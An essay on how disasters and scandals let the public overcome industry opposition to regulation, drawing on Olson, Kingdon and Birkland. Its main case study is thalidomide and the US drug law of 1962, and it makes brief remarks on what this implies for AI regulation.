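# When disasters and scandals let the public overcome industry opposition, and what this implies for AI

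## Why organised industries usually win, and what a disaster or scandal changes

Most rules that protect people from an industry set the public against a small number of firms. Political scientists call the firms a concentrated interest, meaning a small group in which each member has much to gain or lose from a policy. The public is diffuse, meaning that it is large but each person has only a little at stake. On many questions of regulation the public loses despite its numbers, even in a democracy, and the usual explanation is that the firms organise and the public does not.

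Organised industries sometimes lose after a disaster or scandal. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Oil spills, a nuclear accident, a banking crisis and leaked internal company documents have helped bring about other measures that an industry had resisted. This matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies build the frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, interviewed by Kempf (2026) in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, sees a wide split over AI between a public that wants guardrails and a political elite that would rather let the companies proceed.

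### Olson's collective action problem

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a common interest is not enough to make people organise, contrary to what economists and political scientists had long assumed. He reasoned that if a group wins a rule, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to win it, and that in a large group no one member's effort makes a noticeable difference. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, even when everyone in the group agrees on what they want and how to get it. The difficulty of getting people to contribute to a shared benefit that they would receive anyway is called the collective action problem.

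A hypothetical example shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule for some product. The rule would cost each of the ten firms that make the product $100 million and leave each of its hundred million buyers $20 better off. The total cost is $1 billion and the total benefit is $2 billion, so judged by total gains and losses, the rule ought to pass. Suppose also that taking part in politics (finding out about the bill, working out who is blocking it, writing to a representative) takes $50 worth of a buyer's time and effort.

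A buyer would spend $50 to write a letter and gain $20 from the rule, so she would lose money even if she knew her letter would get the rule passed. In practice her letter will almost certainly not change the result. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, its expected value to her is two thousandths of a cent. If she stood to gain $500, ten times the cost of taking part, the expected value would still be only a twentieth of a cent. She therefore has little reason to write mainly because she gets the money whether or not she helps and her help hardly matters, rather than because $20 is a small sum.

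The buyers as a group are losing out by not campaigning. If letters from a million of them were enough to carry the rule, the campaign would take $50 million worth of effort and gain buyers $2 billion. But each letter-writer would end up $30 worse off, while the other 99 million buyers would each gain $20 without doing anything.

If a $5 million lobbying campaign lowers the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points, it is worth $10 million to a firm facing a $100 million bill, so the firm gains even if its nine competitors contribute nothing. Firms have free riders too. The campaign is worth $100 million to the industry as a whole, and Olson expected small groups to do less than would suit them all. But in his entry *collective action* (2008) for an economics dictionary, he noted that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members and only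 a millionth in a group of a million. Ten firms can also see who is contributing and bargain over it, which a hundred million strangers cannot do. In this example, the rule fails even though it is worth twice its cost, because every firm lobbies and no buyer does.

Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson attributed this to "selective incentives", which reward or punish individuals according to whether they have done their share. Some trade unions made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations collected dues out of the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives, and doctors' associations offered journals and insurance. Consumers have no such incentives, and Olson observed that there was no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly on their behalf.

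The mix of lobbyists in Washington fits this picture. According to Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a handbook on political analysis, a 2006 directory listed nearly 14,000 organised interests. About 52 per cent were corporations, trade associations or professional bodies, 4 per cent were public interest groups and 1 per cent were unions. The directory records which groups were represented, but not whether they got the policies they wanted.

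Olson put a limit on this claim. He thought particular industries had outsized power over matters of special importance to them, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where they were often the only organised group involved. Business as a whole, in his view, was as poorly organised as other large groups, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare laws. He thought a small group was less powerful on questions that divide the whole nation, because there it faces organised labour and other large organisations. An industry therefore has good reason to keep its disputes from becoming national issues.

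### Who gains, who pays and who is watching

The safety rule is one of four cases that the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs each fall on a few people or many.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | A tax loophole for one industry |
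| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | The safety rule above |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | A fight between employers and a union over labour law |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A state pension paid for by a general tax |

Industries do best in client politics, since the people who pay rarely notice. Entrepreneurial politics is named for the person who has to take up the cause of an unorganised majority against an organised minority. Such people occasionally succeed, and Wilson meant his scheme partly to correct writers who thought they never could. He had sent students into government agencies to test "capture" theory, in which regulators end up serving the industries they oversee. He considered such theories misguided, according to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers.

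Wilson's table is more useful for describing politics than for predicting it. Cameron objects that politics helps decide who bears a policy's costs, so we cannot treat those costs as fixed in advance. He prefers to ask which side has organised. He adds that although politicians generally ignore the unorganised, they may look after the general public if they believe it is likely enough to get upset and vote on the issue.

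That exception depends on public attention. Culpepper argued in a 2011 book that business does best in "quiet politics", on technical questions that few voters follow. A legislator can disregard majority support for a rule if hardly anyone will base their vote on it. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) distinguishes between the policy people want (their preference) and how important it is to them (its salience). It points out that if preferences shift but salience stays low, politicians may see no reason to antagonise an established lobby.

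The effect of public attention also depends on what people are discussing. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research by Schiff on whether social media discussion of AI influenced the US Congress. Public attention led legislators' attention when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics.

### Windows, focusing events and fading interest

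The public does not draft laws, even when it is paying attention. In 1984 John Kingdon, who had studied the US federal government, described policymaking as three largely separate streams. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) starts with the view Kingdon rejected, that officials notice a problem, then experts devise solutions, and then politicians choose the best one.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers have come to see as needing action, a small fraction of those they could worry about. The policy stream consists of proposals that congressional staff, academics and analysts suggest, criticise and revise, often for years, until some look workable, affordable and tolerable to the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream is the willingness of those in power to act, which depends on elections, pressure from interest groups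 and what politicians take to be the national mood.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Public attention can jump to a new problem within a day, but a serious proposal takes years to prepare, so anyone who starts drafting after the headlines appear will probably finish too late.

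A policy entrepreneur is a person who works on a proposal in advance and pushes for it when a window opens. In the worked example, she might be a legislator who has introduced the safety rule in three consecutive sessions without getting it out of committee. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues list what such a person needs: a persuasive account of the problem, a solution prepared before she draws attention to the problem, and the judgement to act while policymakers are willing to listen.

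A measure that reaches the agenda must still be adopted. Signé reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window in two, one for reaching the agenda and another for adoption. Vetoes and party numbers matter most in the adoption stage, and an industry with a few well-placed allies can still win there after losing the public argument. Kingdon's language is so flexible, however, that almost any reform looks in hindsight like three streams meeting, and Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask how far anyone can make the metaphor testable.

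Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the jolt that pushes a problem forward, and he used it loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997. In the version given by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper of which Birkland is a co-author, an event qualifies if it:

- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come;
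- does or threatens that harm to a definable area or community; and
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention a disaster will attract. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even the COVID-19 pandemic fell outside the classic definition, because experts had expected something like it, it built up over weeks and it spread everywhere.

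Culpepper and colleagues find Birkland's definition too narrow because it would exclude the 2008 financial crisis, whose harms were widespread and which the bank Goldman Sachs saw coming well before the public did. They would also include corporate scandals, which are publicised revelations of wrongdoing, with or without a disaster. For scandals at least, the two positions seem fairly close. A company may have known about its own misconduct for a decade, but when someone leaks the documents, voters and legislators learn of it at the same time. If the event is the revelation rather than the misconduct, scandals mostly meet Birkland's condition of simultaneous discovery.

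Public interest in a problem does not last. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem exists for some time but is known mainly to specialists. Then an event brings what he called "alarmed discovery" and considerable confidence that something can be done. As people gradually learn what a remedy would cost and who would have to give something up, their interest declines and another problem takes its place. Delay is therefore a sensible strategy for an industry that opposes a rule.

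Birkland is less pessimistic than Downs, because an event can produce a law or an agency that outlasts the public's attention. DeLeo and colleagues cite the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed a long deadlock in Congress and the Exxon Valdez spill. But in the research they review, a single event is usually not enough to create an opportunity for new policy, and experience with a problem usually has to accumulate first. They also note that many laws passed after a disaster only send more money to existing programmes.

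### What an event changes in the example

Suppose the product kills forty people in one town in a single weekend, and a newspaper prints a memo showing that one of the ten firms knew of the fault. The rule still costs each firm $100 million and brings each buyer $20, or perhaps rather more now that she has seen what the fault can do. But the arithmetic above gave the same result at $500, so on Olson's reasoning she should still stay at home. The disaster and the memo change the circumstances around her individual stake.

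News coverage of a disaster or scandal gives people information they would otherwise have to find themselves. Most of the $50 was the cost of finding out what the bill said and why it mattered. If that part came to $45, only $5 of effort remains, for signing a petition or remembering a name at the next election. Culpepper and colleagues argue that a corporate scandal also reduces a complicated policy question to a morality tale with an obvious villain. Scandals make people angry too, and angry people will act even when the effort outweighs what they stand to gain. In the researchers' survey experiments, anger accounted for part of the rise in support for regulation among people who had read about a scandal.

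The event also stirs latent opinion, meaning views that people hold but do not act on until something rouses them. The political scientist V. O. Key, who coined the phrase, thought governments worry about this kind of opinion because they cannot tell whether people will act on it. Taeku Lee, who wrote the 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash* with Culpepper, explained how it differs from ordinary opinion in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* Governments can read ordinary opinion in the polls, and they know what activists and lobbies think, but latent opinion is hidden from them. Culpepper told Kempf that a scandal partly changes what people think and partly rouses views they already hold. The views mostly exist already, but matters such as immigration and taxes crowd them out until the scandal pulls them together into something people can put into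 words.

Lee's other mechanism is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Before the deaths, a buyer who distrusted the industry might have thought she was nearly alone. Afterwards, she had seen the same front page as everyone else and knew they had seen it too.

Lee presents this as a way of overcoming the collective action problem, but strictly speaking, that claims too much. Common knowledge helps people who would act if they were sure others would too. Olson's buyer has a different problem, because the surer she is that a million others will write, the less reason she has to write herself. If scandals worked only by turning buyers into lobbyists, we should expect them to achieve little.

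The argument is much stronger when applied to politicians, who also see the front page. A legislator only has to believe that enough voters will remember how she voted, and many of them will vote anyway, even if they never write to her. Getting the rule passed now also earns her credit that she doesn't have to share with a hundred million people, so she has the private reward for public work that Olson's buyers lack. Cameron adds the condition that voters must be able to trace the outcome back to the politician. A recorded vote a few weeks after a disaster makes that very easy.

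The same publicity discourages the industry's allies from defending it. The firms have as much money and as much reason to spend it as before, but their spending has less influence. Suppose the $5 million campaign, which used to cut the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points, now cuts it by half a point because few legislators want to appear on television defending the company in the memo. That reduction is worth $500,000 to a single firm, a tenth of what the campaign costs.

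Culpepper and Lee believe something like this happened in the US Senate in 2010, when Republican resistance to a bank reform bill gave way after public hearings on Goldman Sachs. In a passage quoted in Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), they write that no one in Congress had changed their mind about the bill and that "what changed was the political cost to Republicans of opposing the bill".

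It is less clear how often events have this effect. Lee conceded to Grossmann that the average effect across all scandals might be neither large nor positive, and said that he and Culpepper set out to show what is possible rather than what is typical. Prospect's reviewer is more doubtful, noting that the book's most compelling examples are at least ten years old and asking whether a public that gets its news from rival sources can still reach a shared understanding of an event.

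### What counts as overcoming an industry

The public has overcome an industry only when a government adopts a binding measure that the industry had been blocking. The hearings, apologies and voluntary pledges that usually follow a disaster don't count, because an industry can live with them. Nor does a law that the leading firms wanted anyway, or one that only gives an existing agency more money. Even a measure that counts can turn out to be weak or lose its force later. Culpepper told Grossmann that he expects industries to gradually weaken most reforms once the public's anger has gone.

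Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is a powerful tool for that purpose in the United States. An industry that has lost in several state legislatures can undo those defeats with one act of Congress, if the federal law is weaker than the state laws it displaces. The federal law can also be stricter, so preemption does not always favour the industry.

A near miss is an event that could have caused great harm but did not, such as a reactor fault that operators catch in time. It can meet Birkland's definition, which includes events that only reveal a possible harm, but there are no victims for the news to show. A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act against a larger danger. If an AI system nearly shut down a power grid, that would be a near miss and perhaps also a warning shot. If an AI system killed one person, that would not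 be a near miss, because the harm was real, but it could be a warning shot if people saw it as a sign of something worse.

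## Thalidomide and the US drug law of 1962

Twice in the twentieth century, Congress passed a stalled drug bill soon after a medicine proved to be poisonous. The first law, in 1938, created the approval system that thalidomide's American distributor later tried to get the drug through. The second, in 1962, followed the thalidomide disaster.

### The elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

In 1937 a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a drug company in Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Massengill checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test whether it was toxic, and no law required it to. The company sent out 633 shipments of the product, named Elixir Sulfanilamide. The Scientist's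 *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the agency had the power to do this only because of the product's name. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't, so the FDA could charge Massengill with misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

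A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, later complained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the public knew almost nothing about it. As far as he could tell, the New York Times had put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He thought newspapers kept quiet largely because they feared losing advertising.

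Cavers nevertheless believed that some law was nearly always going to pass. The food, drug and cosmetics firms depended on customers' goodwill, and killing the bill might have made customers think they had something to hide. So the firms sought a narrow law that would leave their business alone but be respectable enough to end the debate.

Scholars commonly say that new regulation follows disasters. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls this the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event rouses the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate, and uses the 1938 Act as its case. The accounts by Cavers and Ballentine support only part of this narrative. Ballentine writes that the two sides had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but Congress had still not acted. The deaths prompted Congress to act on the bill, and President Roosevelt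 signed it in June 1938.

The deaths probably influenced what the law contained more than whether it passed. Cavers's group had written a bill for an agency that would catch offenders after the fact, and he thought a general licensing system was politically impractical. After the elixir deaths, Congress added a section requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. This requirement was a limited form of licensing, and it was the part of the Act that later mattered for thalidomide.

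### Kefauver's bill before the scandal

The 1938 Act left large gaps. A manufacturer had to submit evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, approval was automatic. Doctors could give unapproved drugs to patients as research with almost no supervision and did not have to tell the patients that the drugs were experimental.

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who had run for vice-president in 1956, became interested in these gaps through his work as chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. In December 1959 he opened hearings on why drugs cost so much, and the question of whether they worked came up during the testimony. A former medical director of a drug company said the industry's trouble was not its many failed drugs but that firms "market so many of their failures".

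In April 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill, S. 1552, that would have made manufacturers prove their drugs were effective and given the FDA more control over testing. It would also have weakened the patents that let a company charge what it liked for a new drug.

The manufacturers' association hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and looked for allies. The most useful was the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of American doctors. Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* shows that this alliance was not easy to form, because many doctors disliked the industry's advertising and blamed it for the cost of treatment. But both groups feared a larger government role in medicine, at a time when reformers were also campaigning for public health insurance for the elderly. Hugh Hussey, who chaired the AMA's board, argued that only a physician could judge whether a drug would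 work for a particular patient. The AMA's president told an industry audience that the attacks on patents, the plan for health insurance and the proposals on drug testing were "all phases of a single effort".

The Kennedy administration gave Kefauver little help. Wilbur Cohen, who handled legislation for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, recalled in an oral history that one part of Kefauver's bill was "problem number 37" for him and his colleagues in 1961 (National Library of Medicine, *Wilbur J. Cohen*, 1974). They were working on federal aid for schools and on Medicare. The department's secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, testified that September that he supported the bill's aims, but he did not support the bill itself.

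In the spring of 1962 the subcommittee removed most of the patent provisions. Sometime that year Kennedy asked Cohen to work out a compromise on patents with Kefauver. Cohen replied that he would do so only if the president ordered him to, and Kennedy did not. Cohen's reason was that no compromise with Kefauver would win over the conservative senators who controlled the outcome.

James Eastland, the chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, told Cohen to go into the room next to his office and said he would accept anything Cohen could agree on with the men there. The two who mattered were a lawyer for the committee's Republicans and Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug industry. Nobody represented Kefauver. Cohen saw nothing improper in this. He said the Republican senators would have checked any offer with the industry anyway, so negotiating directly with its lawyer saved time.

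The talks produced about a dozen amendments, which Senator Everett Dirksen introduced in committee in June 1962. Kefauver, who had not known about them, went to the Senate floor and denounced a "secret meeting". The historian interviewing Cohen said that the amendments "had really sort of gutted the bill". Later that month Ribicoff told a House committee that the administration did not support the amendments, which left its position unclear. Tobbell describes the bill at this point as "all but dead".

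### How thalidomide became an American scandal

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative. Unlike barbiturates, it seemed harmless even in large amounts. Doctors also recommended it for morning sickness, and companies sold it in more than forty countries.

Richardson-Merrell, an American company, applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency that summer. It was the second she had reviewed, and her supervisors chose it because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she and two colleagues found that the German documents were badly translated, that it was unclear how well the body absorbed the drug, and that many of the doctors' reports read like testimonials.

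Kelsey returned the application as incomplete before the sixty days ran out, which prevented automatic approval. Each time Merrell sent more material, she asked for better data before the new period ended. The company telephoned and visited her repeatedly and complained to her superiors, who backed her. Early in 1961 she read a report in the British Medical Journal that long-term users were suffering nerve damage. She had studied the effects of drugs on pregnant rabbits, so she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, but the company had none. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, and she later said that her objections had been largely theoretical.

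In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz announced that he suspected thalidomide of causing an outbreak of severe birth defects, in which children had shortened or missing limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany that month, and Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University who had examined affected babies in Germany, described them to FDA staff, and she later informed Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press carried a couple of reports, but press coverage more or less ended there, according to the FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

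The usual account of 1962 tends to omit these months. The disaster was already known when the industry's lawyer met with Cohen, and the June amendments came about seven months after Grünenthal withdrew the drug from the German market. The injuries to thousands of children abroad had not made it any harder for senators to weaken the bill.

The situation changed in July, when Kefauver and his staff took the story to the Washington Post. On 15 July the paper ran a front-page article by Morton Mintz, with a photograph of Kelsey and a headline calling her a heroine of the FDA. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, Mintz told the story as a tragedy for Europe and a triumph for the United States. A reader might reasonably have concluded that the existing law worked.

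While Merrell waited for approval of thalidomide, it distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand American doctors as research, although it had told the FDA that about fifty were involved. It also told doctors they need not bother much with records. About 20,000 patients received the drug, of whom 624 were reported as pregnant according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), and at least 207 according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

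The FDA counts 17 affected births in the United States. In about ten of those cases the drug came from Merrell's trial, and in about seven the parents had brought it from abroad. The true number may be higher. According to a review in Religion & Liberty Online, the novelist Jennifer Vanderbes found in her book on the subject that the drug had harmed dozens of American children.

Thalidomide was close to a near miss for most Americans. It had the political force of a disaster because newspapers could show the European victims, and the American clinical trial gave readers a reason to think about the medicines they had at home. As in other scandals, the focusing event was the revelation in July rather than the harm, which had built up over several years. Kefauver was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, and he helped open the policy window himself by supplying the story that saved his bill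 when it was about to fail.

Congress then moved quickly. At a press conference in August, Kennedy warned families that they might still have the drug at home. On 3 August he sent Eastland amendments that he called "essential to strengthen" the bill (*Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1962). The Senate passed it on 23 August with no votes against. The House approved the final version by 347 to 0 on 4 October (Voteview, *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*), and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's article.

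No senator who had wanted the bill weakened in June voted against the stronger one in August. Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported that congressional leaders had heard a "wail of public anguish" and feared it would turn into a roar. This is the fear of latent opinion that V. O. Key described. A senator who repeated the industry's arguments now risked appearing to defend the company that had handed out thalidomide.

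### What passed and what the industry kept out

The new law is usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after the senator and his House counterpart, Oren Harris. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* lists its main provisions for the FDA. The table combines this list with the fuller accounts by Seidman, Swann, Tobbell and Time.

| Subject | Under the 1938 Act | Under the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed before sale | Safety | Safety and efficacy, shown in adequate and well-controlled studies |
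| If the FDA does not respond | Automatic approval after sixty days | No sale until the FDA approves the drug |
| Trials on people | No need to notify the FDA | The company submits its animal results and test plan first, and the FDA can stop the trial |
| Patients in trials | No duty to tell them that a drug is experimental | Doctors need their consent |
| Advertising of prescription drugs | Federal Trade Commission in charge | FDA in charge, and advertisements must state side effects |
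| After approval | Slow legal procedure to withdraw a drug | Companies report adverse effects, and the FDA can withdraw a drug quickly |

The rules on trials and automatic approval addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide. Under them, Merrell could not have given tablets to a thousand doctors without the FDA knowing, and a drug could no longer reach the market just because no reviewer had objected in time.

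Kefauver had begun with drug prices, but the law contained almost nothing to lower them. In the spring, when few voters were following the bill, the subcommittee had removed provisions that would have weakened drug patents, and Congress did not restore them in August. Kefauver also failed to get a rule requiring doctors to prescribe a cheaper generic when one existed. Time magazine reported that the law could not be expected to lower any prices and might raise some by a few cents. Tobbell concludes that the industry's "pricing and profit structure" remained unchanged.

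This division makes sense if the scandal worked by making certain votes politically risky. A senator who opposed supervised trials in August 1962 would have had to explain himself to people who had seen the photographs. Opposing shorter patents carried no such risk, because nobody could blame the birth defects on the price of antibiotics. The public's anger strengthened the parts of the bill related to the birth defects but did not help its original purpose of lowering prices.

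The efficacy requirement had little to do with the thalidomide disaster either, but it was already in the bill. Cohen thought this was why the earlier negotiations had mattered. He told the interviewer that after thalidomide, Congress could simply have passed a bill saying "We're against thalidomide". During the negotiations, he had read the history of the 1938 Act and asked what would still make a difference in ten, twenty or thirty years, since the next disaster would involve some other drug. His answer was a requirement for good manufacturing practice, which had nothing to do with thalidomide and also became law.

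The public won binding rules on testing and efficacy that the industry had been blocking, but it won none on prices. Time magazine expected the law to hurt weaker companies and make little difference to the leading firms, whose standards were already high. But leading firms reported effects on their research in 1963. Eli Lilly's medical director said that paperwork had halved the number of researchers registered to test its drugs in two years, and an executive at Lederle said the company had closed "a lot of projects".

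The industry began to recover its influence while the scandal was still in the news. In the summer of 1962 the manufacturers' association set up and paid for a Commission on Drug Safety, with about equal numbers of members from companies and universities. The commission recommended a permanent body of experts to advise the government, which its chairman compared to a supreme court. Tobbell argues that the alliance between drug companies and academic doctors gave the industry a say in drug policy for the rest of the decade and helped it resist further reform, including renewed attempts to promote generic drugs.

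Congress quickly lost interest in paying for the new system. At the height of the scandal, Kennedy had announced a 25 per cent increase in the FDA's staff. According to John Connor, the president of the drug company Merck, Congress removed the money a few months later. The agency now had to judge whether each new drug worked, with fewer people than Kennedy had promised.

### Why West Germany took longer

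West Germany reformed more slowly than the United States, even though thalidomide injured more than 2,500 babies there, against the official US count of 17. The size of a disaster therefore doesn't by itself decide how quickly a country reforms. West Germany's first national medicines law, passed in 1961 shortly before Lenz's announcement, mainly required companies to register their drugs. A 1964 amendment required them to submit reports of their testing. Parliament did not pass a comprehensive law requiring companies to prove quality, safety and efficacy before sale until 1976, and that law took effect in 1978.

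The timing was due in good part to European Community directives, which by then required member states to demand such proof. The first directive, in 1965, was partly a response to thalidomide, so the disaster did contribute to the German law, but slowly and through these directives.

One likely reason for the gap is that the United States, unlike West Germany, already had a bill in committee. It was Kefauver's, and he had spent two and a half years collecting evidence. The German parliament had just finished its work on drug legislation in 1961. The United States also had an agency that reviewed drugs before sale, and an official there whom newspapers could present as a heroine. That made it easy to argue for giving the agency more power.

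The historian Arthur Daemmrich offers another explanation. According to a description of his book *Pharmacopolitics*, he traces the two countries' differences to their "therapeutic cultures", meaning the relations among government, patients, doctors and the industry. *The environments of reproductive and birth defects research* cautions against attributing the whole contrast to thalidomide, since the two countries had similar industries and similar science. A later German dispute suggests that the thalidomide disaster alone did not give patients the advantage. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021) studied the controversy over Duogynon, a hormonal pregnancy test that parents suspected of causing birth defects. Journalists and whistleblowers supported the parents, but the companies, scientific experts and government officials opposing them controlled most of the information.

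The comparison shows that the number of victims does not determine how quickly a country reforms, but two countries are too few to settle which of these differences mattered most.

### Whether proof of efficacy was new

Thalidomide was an effective but unsafe sedative, and the FDA had been responsible for drug safety since 1938. Popular histories nonetheless often present the law's efficacy rule as the lesson of the disaster. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* criticizes the law on these grounds, arguing that its main changes addressed a problem the disaster had not revealed. This is a fair criticism of the efficacy rule, but it overlooks the law's new controls on drug trials, even though most of the affected American children in the official count were harmed through the thalidomide trial.

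The rule also partly continued what the FDA was already doing. George Larrick, then the FDA's commissioner, testified in 1964 that the agency had long considered whether life-saving drugs worked. He explained that it had to, because under a dictionary definition of safety it would have had to take insulin off the market. A dangerous drug can be acceptable only if it does some good. Swann likewise says that before 1962 the FDA decided in selected cases that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective.

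Seidman's figures for one company, Parke-Davis, suggest that the agency's demands were growing before the law changed. The company's application for a new drug ran to 27 pages in 1938, 73 in 1948, 430 in 1958 and, for a contraceptive, 12,370 in 1962. These were different kinds of drug, so the comparison is rough, but a law signed in October 1962 can hardly explain all of the increase. The earlier growth also fits the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, which, according to Reason's review *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, documents how FDA officials used opportunities to extend their influence.

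Before 1962, Seidman notes, the agency could consider efficacy but could not require companies to submit evidence of it. The amendments let it refuse any new drug that lacked such evidence and apply the same test to drugs already on the market. The agency had already judged efficacy in some cases, and that experience may be part of the reason Congress could act within three months.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

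The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known criticism of the law. He started by counting "new chemical entities," meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

That fall might have happened without the law, so Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, built a model of how many drugs companies would otherwise have introduced. He assumed that companies want more formulas on the market when they expect to sell more drugs, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they already have. In simplified form:

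*new drugs this year = a + b × (recent prescriptions) + c × (recent spending on doctors) − k × (drugs introduced so far)*

Peltzman measured prescriptions and spending as logarithms of three-year averages, centred two years earlier because a new drug took about two years to develop. He estimated the constants from data for 1948 to 1962. His estimate of *k* was about 0.67, meaning that companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. He then applied the equation to figures from after 1962, and it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year. The actual average was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

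The number of new drugs introduced in the United States also fell relative to Britain, from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71.

Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962. He reasoned that if companies had been deceiving doctors, demand for a new drug would have started high and fallen once doctors discovered that it did not work. He found little difference between demand soon after a drug's introduction and demand four years later, and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. As Seidman summarises the figures, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman estimated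 that the net effect was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings in 1973 largely to refute Peltzman. The FDA objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before the law, and it was right. Introductions fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. But Peltzman's model accounted for almost all of that earlier fall and still predicted a recovery, which did not happen. The FDA's better argument was that he was counting the wrong thing, since by its own reckoning the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's classification was subjective and that an unpublished version of the same list did show a significant change.

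The estimate seems weakest in its use of demand to measure a drug's worth, which Nelson attacked. Seidman explains that doctors cannot learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, and that they relied heavily on what manufacturers told them. If so, steady demand over four years could mean that a drug worked or that nobody had discovered it didn't. Peltzman's figure for the waste prevented may therefore be much too low. The model for the number of drugs also uses only fifteen years of data. And the 5 to 10 per cent figure leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated separately and far more speculatively, so it does not count any disaster the law prevented.

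The FDA found it harder to dismiss the work of the pharmacologist William Wardell, who compared particular drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that American patients were going without useful treatments. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff blamed a single sceptical official. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements that the United States had not lagged behind Britain. Wardell agreed that approvals had by then improved markedly, and he wanted to modify regulation but keep it, whereas Peltzman wanted the amendments repealed.

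So the law probably delayed or prevented some valuable drugs, though Peltzman's estimate of the loss is unreliable. Patients can't know that they are missing a drug no company developed, so they are even less likely to organise than the buyers of an overpriced one. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, said that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise the approval of drugs that the agency had stopped counting. He could not find a single hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug.

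## Three oil spills: Santa Barbara in 1969, Exxon Valdez in 1989 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010

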